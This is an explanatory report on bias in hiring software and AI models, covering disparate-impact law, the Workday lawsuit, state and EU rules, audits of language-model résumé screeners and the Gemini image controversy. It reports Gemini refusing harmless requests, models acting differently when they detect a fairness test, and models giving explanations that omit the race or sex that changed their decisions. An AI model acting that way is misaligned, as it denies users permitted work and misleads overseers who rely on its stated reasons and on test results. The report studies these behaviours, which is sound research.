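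If the vendor drops the feature, at least six white applicants lose a recommendation. By the office's reasoning, they could complain of disparate treatment because the vendor changed the model to alter the racial balance. Their complaint is weaker if the change came before anyone applied. The majority in Ricci objected to discarding results candidates had already earned, but said employers may consider in advance how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. Applicants also have no obvious claim to credit for something irrelevant to the job. If the feature did predict performance, however, those applicants would have a real grievance and the employer would get weaker staff. Some Black applicants with unbroken records might also lose their recommendations, which the improved figure for their group would not show.

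A vendor might instead keep the feature and lower the threshold for Black applicants, which is the easiest way to avoid disparate impact. But a white applicant who scored between the two thresholds could claim disparate treatment and should win, because the 1991 statute that codified disparate impact also forbids different cut-off scores by race in employment tests.

The example shows a problem with the office's position. An employer who refuses an equally effective model with a smaller racial gap gives people reason to infer that it wanted the gap, but on the office's account, an employer who adopts the model to shrink the gap is acting on race. If the two models are equally good, the smaller gap may be the only reason to switch, so telling the employer to choose on the merits may not solve this.

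Defenders of disparate impact also face a difficulty, because a vendor could train hundreds of models and keep the one with the smallest racial disparities, which is hard to distinguish from balancing by race. They need to distinguish removing a barrier that serves no useful purpose from working backwards from a racial target. A vendor can make its case more credible by recording what each feature contributes to prediction before it looks at the results for each group.

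### Mobley v. Workday

The private case that the commission supported is the main American test of whether a software company can be liable for disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected for all of them, sometimes within hours. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) adds, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, that his résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

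The plaintiffs say there were more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers in total in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But chances vary enormously between people and jobs, so Mobley's record proves little without a comparison of rejection rates between groups.

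Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate and allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. Workday is not the applicants' employer, but an employer's agent can also be liable. According to the law firm Akin, the court found it plausible that customers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court's 2025 order on Midpage describes one Workday tool that rates the match between an applicant's skills and the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs allege that another tool learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends similar people less often.

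In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's employment law continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she considers Workday directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. Because Workday allegedly runs the tools from California, applicants who live elsewhere can rely on the California law too. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans on procedural grounds, because the earlier complaints had covered only Black applicants and nobody had asked permission to add another group.

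In May 2025, Lin provisionally certified the age-discrimination part of the case as a collective action, a suit that individuals choose to join, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused Workday an early appeal against her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. The Justice Department's opinion poses little direct threat to this part of the case because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age aside, since the Constitution does not treat distinctions by age as suspect as it does distinctions by race.

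In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the classes would take in millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and that a judge could decide only job by job whether it had acted as an employer's agent. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contained no ages. Workday also says that 112 of the employers had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups.

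The last argument is weaker than it looks, because rejected applicants would tell much the same story whether or not the software had made their rejection more likely. A useful test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers, but the data needed on applicants' ages is missing. This hurts the applicants, who have to prove the impact.

Counting results job by job worked in applicants' favour in the pymetrics study, but in court it would favour the vendor, because few people can afford to sue over a single vacancy. A court could compare applicants within each job and still hear the claims together, much as researchers can average the gaps within jobs. This makes sense only if every job used the same tool. Workday's strongest argument may therefore be that the three challenged features came from two different companies, which trained them on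 different data. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Colorado and the other states

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone had sued. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law on 9 April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the suit two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. It also objected to an exemption for discrimination meant to advance diversity or redress past discrimination. This second objection does not depend on predicting how companies would respond, because the exemption was written into the law.

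A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The state's attorney general had also said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, and relies on disclosure instead (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

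The replacement law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit and several other services. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a company will have to give notice that it uses such a tool and, after an unfavourable decision, explain in plain language what part the tool played. The person can then ask to correct factual errors in her data, but not the score. A rejected applicant could fix a wrong date on her record, but she would not learn whether the software rejects people like her more often, and this law no longer requires the company to find out.

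Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave its starting date as 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) complains that this promise does not bind the state, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. Businesses are right to want certainty, but a delay would leave applicants without even the notices.

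Other states have gone further. Since 1 October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Under California's new rules, which also start on 1 January, businesses that let software make significant decisions without human involvement must generally offer an opt-out or a human appeal. The rules exempt some hiring tools that assess ability if they work without unlawfully discriminating, which gives employers that want the exemption a reason to test for bias. The federal government is moving in the opposite direction, with an executive order against state AI laws as well as its order against "woke AI".

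### Europe's rule and its draft standard

In European Union law, the equivalent of disparate impact is called "indirect discrimination." A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. This is much more demanding than the American office's test, under which a practice would pass if it were helpful.

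Equality bodies have already applied European discrimination rules to algorithms. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator each found that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements discriminated by sex. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that in France women made up 93% of those who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, though the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Facebook's owner, Meta, said it was showing advertisements to the people most likely to be interested. Meta may well be right about that, but women who would have liked a mechanic's job could not apply for vacancies they never saw.

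The AI Act adds duties for companies that build high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. Under Article 10, they must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The Act also allows companies, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to find and correct bias. It does not specify which fairness measure to use.

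Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. As Napolitano describes it, a company must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list is longer than Title VII's and includes disability, age and social origin. For each risk, the company chooses and justifies a fairness measure, sets its error tolerance before testing, and records all this in a "bias profile". These steps would settle the groups, the measure and the tolerance in advance, which is more than New York's audit law does. They would also prevent a company from testing first and then picking a measure it happened to pass.

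The company still chooses which fairness measure to use, and that choice can change who gets an interview. In Napolitano's example, 100 candidates wear blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 wear red shoes, 20 of them qualified. A company that chooses statistical parity might recommend 30 from each group. At least ten of the recommended red-shoe candidates would then be unqualified, and at least 20 qualified blue-shoe candidates would not be recommended. A company that aims to recommend 80% of the qualified people in each group would recommend 40 blue-shoe and 16 red-shoe candidates, if it recommended no unqualified people. The impact ratio would be 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold. Either company could give a respectable justification, but the second would have to trust its records of who is qualified, which past discrimination against people in red shoes may have distorted.

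Lawmakers have a good reason not to impose one measure, because equal false positive rates make some sense for fraud investigations and very little for letters about unclaimed benefits. Companies are also not entirely free to choose, since a system can meet the standard and still break the law on indirect discrimination. But someone has to bring that case, and Napolitano points out that only the company and the authorities would see the bias profile. Most high-risk systems would also not need an outside audit before use. A rejected candidate would have no right to learn which measure the company had chosen or how large a gap it had accepted.

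The draft requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends tests of its real-world outcomes. Amsterdam's model and many of the pymetrics models looked acceptable before use, then produced gaps between groups of real applicants. A company whose system did the same could complete its bias profile without any record of the people it had unfairly turned away.

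## Language models that screen job applicants

Pymetrics built a separate model for each job. An employer can now instead give résumés to a general-purpose language model, such as Claude or GPT, with a paragraph of instructions. Developers train these models to avoid prejudiced answers, but do not tailor the training to any one employer's decisions. Researchers have tested which applicants the models favour and reached opposite conclusions.

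### Changing only the name

The usual test for hiring bias comes from economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. When applications differ only in the name, a consistent gap in callbacks must come from the name or what it suggests, which can include class and education as well as race.

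In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 language models. They made 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings and asked each model whether to give the applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave the same answer for both applicants in 94% of pairs. It recommended interviewing only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. This gap is smaller than the 5.8% of pairs in which the answers differed, because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

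Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured white names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

A name-swap test shows which group scores higher, but not whether a name raised one group's score or lowered the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore added résumés with no name. One model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or white. Another model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A name-swap test cannot detect a penalty that applies equally to all named applicants.

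### Studies that disagree

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found that Black applicants were at a disadvantage. The study tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are. The researchers ranked 554 résumés by their similarity to each job description and selected the top 10%. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. White male names did better than Black male names in every test. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they don't measure how large the disadvantage was.

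The white names were also about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names, because the researchers wanted to match the American population. That makes the test realistic, but a model that favoured common names regardless of race would appear to favour white people.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the reverse with conversational models. In their initial short tests, instructions against bias left almost no gap between groups. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions against bias, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage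 points. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not remove the preference.

For 63 résumés, one model's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, but none of its stated reasons mentioned either. An employer would not have found the effect by reading the models' explanations.

Several larger tests followed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 18 models, which were told each applicant's race and sex explicitly. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, some several years old, to estimate each applicant's salary.

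| Study | Task | Sign of the applicant's group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Phone interview, yes or no | Name | Later models showed no racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, yes or no, ranking | Name | None of 36 comparisons was significant after correction |
| Chupilkin | Score out of 100 for a final interview | Stated outright | Black applicants scored 1.14 points higher than white ones, and women 0.37 higher than men |
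| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive phrases | Estimates for men were 0.98% to 2.82% higher |

### What could explain the conflict

Vohra and Ravikiran point out that such studies differ in their models, résumés, signals and questions all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Some explanations are still more plausible than others.

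An embedding model measures how alike two texts are, and training that makes a chatbot's answers less prejudiced may do little to change that measurement. Wilson and Caliskan's result for embedding models is therefore weak evidence about chatbots, and a good result for a chatbot is weak evidence about a ranking system that uses embeddings.

Bias can also depend on the task, so a model could recommend more women for interview and still suggest paying them less. In the salary study, though, the women's résumés also contained different phrases, such as "people manager" where the men's had "technical lead". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same phrases, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third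 and three fifths of the gap, and the phrases explained the rest. A woman whose referees describe her as supportive could therefore be paid less even if the model ignored her name.

The amount of detail in the prompt may explain the sharpest disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap using minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks found almost none until they added details about the company. None of the 2026 tests in the table added descriptions of a company's culture, so they do not show whether newer models still produce a gap when given one.

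Models might also behave better when a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under different names and later asked what the request had been for. In 89% of cases, the answer was a test of fairness or bias. The models had ranked the four applicants equal every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker candidates, only 2% of answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers still detected no racial gap, so recognition of the test does not explain their result.

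In the same disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a list of four, at least as much as the researchers' estimate for any demographic group. If an employer listed applicants alphabetically, people with names late in the alphabet would be at a disadvantage, and no discrimination law would protect them.

Small gaps in scores can also have large effects, depending on how the employer uses them. The average score in Chupilkin's hiring test was 94.68 out of 100. A one-point gap would matter little if the employer interviewed everyone above 80, but it could decide who gets an interview if the employer chose only the highest scorers and most of them were within a point or two of each other.

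### What fairness training changed

An earlier study also found a preference for disadvantaged groups. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, made by their employer, Anthropic. They used 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, from job offers to visas, and varied the person's age, race and sex. The model was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely to favour older people. When the prompt gave a name instead of stating race or sex, the preferences were much smaller, and the preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

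Gao and colleagues describe models favouring white applicants in 2023 and reversing direction from 2024, but the only 2023 model they tested was GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already showed the opposite tendency.

Tamkin and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or training against racist and sexist answers may have generalised too far, so that the model learned to view certain groups more favourably. Nobody has yet compared models at each stage of training to distinguish between these explanations.

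Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that training could improve what a model said about a group without changing how it judged many of the group's members. They gave models pairs of texts in African American English and standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and asked about the writer without mentioning race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of writers of African American English and 62.1% of writers of standard American English.

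The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose developers had added preference training. They scored the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect suggested the group, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that developers filtered out open racism but didn't include examples that taught models to treat the dialects equally.

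Newer models still have this problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models and found that all of them rated writers of African American English as less hireable, 14 significantly so. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps when a model compared the two versions directly, which is closer to how an employer makes a shortlist. Naming the dialect widened the gap further in two of their three models, whereas naming the race had improved the models' language in the earlier study.

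These experiments mostly used tweets, and few people write résumés in that style, so the bias is more likely to matter when software reads social media posts or conducts written interviews. But the results show why testing with names alone is not enough. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that a name, a dialect and a stated identity are not interchangeable, even when all are meant to indicate the same group.

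### Instructions and internal edits

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Tamkin and colleagues got the best results by telling the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal, or by asking it to decide as if they had been removed from the profile. These instructions reduced the average preference to about 0.15 on the study's scale, which would turn a 50% chance of a favourable answer into about 54%. The new answers still had a correlation of about 92% with the old ones, so the instructions had not made the decisions arbitrary.

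Any employer can add such an instruction, but Karvonen and Marks tried four and still found large gaps once they described a real company. Deleting names does not solve the problem either. The same researchers found that models favoured applicants who mentioned historically Black colleges, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine models that a person's group can be inferred from the prose of an anonymised résumé.

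Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Their method, affine concept editing, works as follows for race:

1. Run the model on invented cases about Black and white people, and average the internal points for each group.
2. Find the direction that runs from one average to the other, after scaling each dimension by how much it normally varies. Call this direction u.
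3. Measure how far along u each average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real application, move every internal point v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, if the averages lie at 1 and 3 along the race direction, the edit moves every applicant to 2 and changes nothing at right angles to that direction. The researchers did the same for sex.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to below one. It also worked when the applicant's college was the only sign of race, although the researchers had found the direction using other cases. The edit lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 points for one model and 3.7 for another.

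Who gains from removing a racial preference depends on which group the model favoured. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white applicants with the same qualifications compete for 400 interviews, and the model favours Black applicants by six percentage points, interviewing 215 of them and 185 white applicants. Removing the preference moves 15 interviews from Black to white applicants. If the model instead favoured white applicants, as Wilson and Caliskan's did, a successful edit would move interviews from white to Black applicants.

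Most employers cannot make this edit themselves because it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell commercial models do not usually provide. The researchers applied it only to models whose weights are public. Other internal edits do not always work so well. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed internal features associated with race and found less racial bias for technical jobs but sometimes more for manual ones. An average across all jobs could hide the harm to applicants for manual work, much as the pooled audit did with the pymetrics results.

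Dialect bias has been harder to fix. Kondapally and colleagues trained one model to give both the dialect and standard versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard version. The gap between the two versions' scores shrank for some traits, such as laziness, but grew for others, including intelligence. The improvements were also less reliable when the model compared the versions side by side.

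### Is a preference for a disadvantaged group a correction?

Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction a failure, because a screener should treat equally qualified people equally. An applicant who loses an interview because of his race has the same complaint whichever race it is. He may also have had few advantages. In Chupilkin's hiring test, white men without degrees had the lowest average of the eight groups, 3.66 points below Black women with degrees.

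More than half of that gap came from education, however. Having a degree added 2.13 points on average, being Black 1.14 and being a woman 0.37. These add up to 3.64, so white men without degrees faced almost no extra penalty for the combination. About a point and a half of the gap plainly depends on race and sex. Employers may have a good reason to value a degree, although every invented applicant already had all the essential skills.

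The preference could be defended as a correction for bias that applicants face after the software has made its choice. Field experiments still find that American employers respond less often to applicants with Black names. Suppose a model passes 53% of Black and 50% of white applicants to a recruiter, who then interviews 38% of those Black applicants and 40% of those white applicants. About 20% of each group gets an interview. If the employer made the model neutral but the recruiter didn't change, Black applicants would be less likely than white applicants to get an interview.

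This is a good reason to look at the whole hiring process before removing a preference, but it does not make the preference a good correction. The example works only because the two biases happen to be about the same size. In the tests by Karvonen and Marks, the preference ranged from almost nothing to 12 points, depending on details unrelated to how much discrimination applicants faced elsewhere. The race adjustment in medicine, by contrast, addressed an error researchers had measured.

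The preference may also miss many of the people with the strongest claim to it. A Black applicant who writes standard English might benefit from her name, while another who uses African American English in a written interview might lose more from his dialect than he gains from his name. Someone who favours positive action could reasonably object to that distribution. Tamkin and colleagues leave the choice to companies, governments and others, and describe their instructions as a dial for controlling the preference. That would at least make someone responsible for it, but the employer would then face the legal objections to correcting by race, and the instructions would have to work with realistic prompts.

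### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model as fair?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair across all its uses. They consider the standard ways of defining fairness and find that each breaks down:

- Developers cannot keep a model unaware of race or sex, because information about both runs through its training text.
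- Equal selection or error rates need a defined population and decision. A general-purpose model has neither, and a model that is fair for one population may be unfair for another.
- Removing information about a group may help in one use and do harm in another. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know it.
- Two systems that are fair separately can be unfair in combination.

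The authors acknowledge that their argument is conceptual and not a mathematical proof. Hiring is a useful test of it because an employer can count whom a model recommends. If the employer uses one model with one set of instructions for one job, it has a defined population and decision. It can calculate an impact ratio without knowing anything about the training data, and it can run a name-swap test before anyone applies. Error rates are harder to measure, but that was equally true of the pymetrics models.

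The hiring example narrows what "impossible" means but does not refute Anthis and colleagues, who accept that people can evaluate a model in a particular context. The internal edit also weakens their third objection. They thought developers would need to remove information very precisely for one task while keeping it for others, and considered this infeasible with the methods of the time. Karvonen and Marks make their change while the model is running, so an employer with access could switch it on for hiring and leave it off for medical questions.

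But a test covers only a very narrow context. A new paragraph about the company can bring back a gap that the test did not find, and a fair shortlist can still go to a biased recruiter. The model may also change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models choose start-ups for investment and repeated the test over 13 months. Providers retired two of the four models from the first round within a year, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the test. The fourth kept its name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly as before.

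Facchini proposes that providers attach a version record to every answer and announce changes, and that each change trigger a new audit. Employers would pay for more tests, and providers would lose some freedom to update their models unannounced. Under New York's current rule, an audit can count for up to a year, while the providers Facchini studied gave at most six months' notice of a change. An employer could therefore post a valid audit of a model it no longer used to screen applicants.

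## Google's image generator and the US order against "woke AI"

An image generator asked for "a doctor" has to invent a person, including a sex and skin colour the user may not have specified, whereas a hiring model chooses between existing applicants. In February 2024 Google's Gemini app drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). About three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped the app from drawing people at all. In July 2025 President Trump cited similar pictures in an order that restricts which AI models the federal government may buy.

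### What Google was trying to do

A Google senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned the tool to show a range, but had failed to account for prompts where one was plainly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that anyone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the bias was "completely unacceptable".

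Raghavan does not discuss the best-known fault of earlier image generators, which tended to draw doctors and executives as white men. The obvious remedy is to show a range of people. The fault comes partly from the training pictures, but a generator can also exaggerate the imbalance in them. Suppose 60% of a country's doctors are men, and 75% of the captioned photographs of doctors show men. A generator that always produces the most typical doctor could draw a man nearly every time. Its developer would then have to correct the output to make it accurate, even if fairness were not a concern.

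### Two prompts

Google wanted its image generator to produce pictures that were accurate, showed many kinds of people, matched the request and offended nobody. These aims conflict in different ways for different prompts.

| Aim | "A doctor" | "A German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate depiction | The mix of people who practise medicine in some particular country | Almost always a white man |
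| Equal visibility | Each sex and ethnic group about equally often | A mix that the German army never had |
| The user's wishes | Unclear unless the prompt says more | Probably a historically plausible soldier |
| Avoiding insult | A range, since an endless row of white men slights everyone else | Nobody from a group the Nazis persecuted, or no picture at all |

When the prompt is "a doctor", accuracy benefits people who want to know what the profession looks like, but someone has to choose which country's figures to use. If Google used American figures, a user in Lagos or Delhi would mostly see doctors unlike her own. Equal visibility benefits girls and members of minorities who rarely see themselves in the role. Other users lose little, because they can ask again if they wanted a different doctor. The tool can't just follow users' wishes when they haven't stated them, so it still needs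 a default. If the default is a white man, Black users have to type "a Black doctor" every time to see someone like themselves, which white men never have to do.

Equal visibility benefits hardly anyone when the picture shows a soldier of Nazi Germany, because the role is not flattering as a doctor's is. A pupil who trusts the picture learns something false, and descendants of people the regime persecuted see their group among the persecutors. A picture of a Black Founding Father does subtler harm by hiding the fact that the founders kept Black people out of power. White users who saw their ancestors disappear from such scenes also had a reasonable complaint. Accuracy does not require every German soldier to be shown as white, since Germany put some Indian and Arab volunteers in uniform, but a user who wanted a picture of one would probably say so.

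The refusals are the easiest part to judge. A user who was refused a picture of a white veterinarian was worse off, and no one else got a picture as a result. Google then paused all image generation of people, which treated every group alike by taking the feature away from everyone.

Google's target was defensible for prompts that don't specify a person's identity, but the company had not limited it to those prompts.

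### Noticing groups when they matter

A common way to make a system fair is to have it ignore group membership. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have relied on this too much. They give other examples of the same problem: Claude said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They use the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to treat groups differently when there is a reason to.

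Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 would give a good score to a model that ignored group differences. The name-swap tests used in hiring also reward ignoring these differences, which is usually right for hiring.

The researchers wrote eight tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In each test, half the questions have an answer that distinguishes between two groups, and the rest have one that treats them the same. Four tests concern facts, such as religious populations, the make-up of occupations, asylum claims and American law. One legal question is whether a clothing shop that bans headgear could refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the baseball cap, because employers must make reasonable allowances for religious practice. The other four tests concern values, such as which of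 two stereotypes does more harm, or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

The study uses two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of the 1,000 "different" questions on which the model picks the correct group.
- Contextual awareness takes those correct answers and divides them by the same number plus all the cases where the model picked a group although it should have treated both alike.

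A model that picks the correct group 600 times out of 1,000 and wrongly distinguishes between groups 200 times scores 0.6 on the first measure and 600/800, or 0.75, on the second. Random guessing scores one third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on existing fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, though no better at recognising differences that did matter.

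The researchers then gave three of the larger models standard instructions to be unbiased. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the questions about values. The exception was the asylum test, where the instructions may have made models more willing to choose one of the two groups than to deny asylum to both. Some correct answers to factual questions became wrong. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. One of the four instructions came from Tamkin and colleagues, who had used it to reduce group preferences in decisions such as job offers. An employer who wants a model to ignore sex when it reads a résumé has good reason to use such an instruction, but a labour economist who asks the same model about women in nursing would do better without it.

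Instructions to notice differences had the reverse effect. They raised difference awareness, but also led the models to distinguish between groups where they should not have. This fits Gemini's failures in both directions. It treated ethnic groups as interchangeable when depicting the German army, where they were not, and apparently treated white people differently in ordinary requests, where there was no reason to. Making the model more sensitive to group differences in every case, or less sensitive in every case, would have fixed one fault and worsened the other.

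The value tests face an objection that does not apply to the factual ones. One value test asks whether there should be a greater effort to bring more members of a group into particular occupations, and a model loses marks for answering "no" when the group is underrepresented. Many people would give that answer after careful thought, so a low score may reflect disagreement with a policy rather than a failure to notice anything. Wang and colleagues accept that their value tests can be contested, and advise users to choose the ones they endorse rather than average all eight. Half of the tests are explicitly about the United States, and newer models may behave differently.

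### What the order requires

The order signed on 23 July 2025, Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), begins with complaints much like those against Gemini, which it does not name. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another would not celebrate the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. The order blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI, and tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles:

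- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

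If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in time, it must charge the vendor for removing the model. The order does not cover private sales. It lets vendors meet the second principle by disclosing their ideological judgements, for example by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation).

The budget office's director, Vought (2025), issued its guidance in December as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad output. For riskier uses, agencies may also ask about system prompts, content filters and bias test results. Agencies had until 11 March 2026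 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

Both documents apply mainly to language models. For image generators, the kind of product that caused the original scandal, agencies need to follow the guidance only "where practicable".

The order is harder to apply to Gemini than its opening suggests. Google deliberately tuned its tool to show a range of people and did not tell users, which looks like a breach if a preference for variety counts as ideological. If Google had published the instruction, it might have complied even if the tool drew the same doctors. If a company does nothing and its tool draws nearly every doctor as a white man, the company has not intentionally encoded anything, so the neutrality principle restricts a developer's correction but not the skew being corrected. The order's truth-seeking principle might cover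 the skew if the user wanted to know what doctors look like, but probably not if he wanted a picture for a birthday card. The Justice Department's reading of employment law also focuses on intention.

### From the order to the contracts

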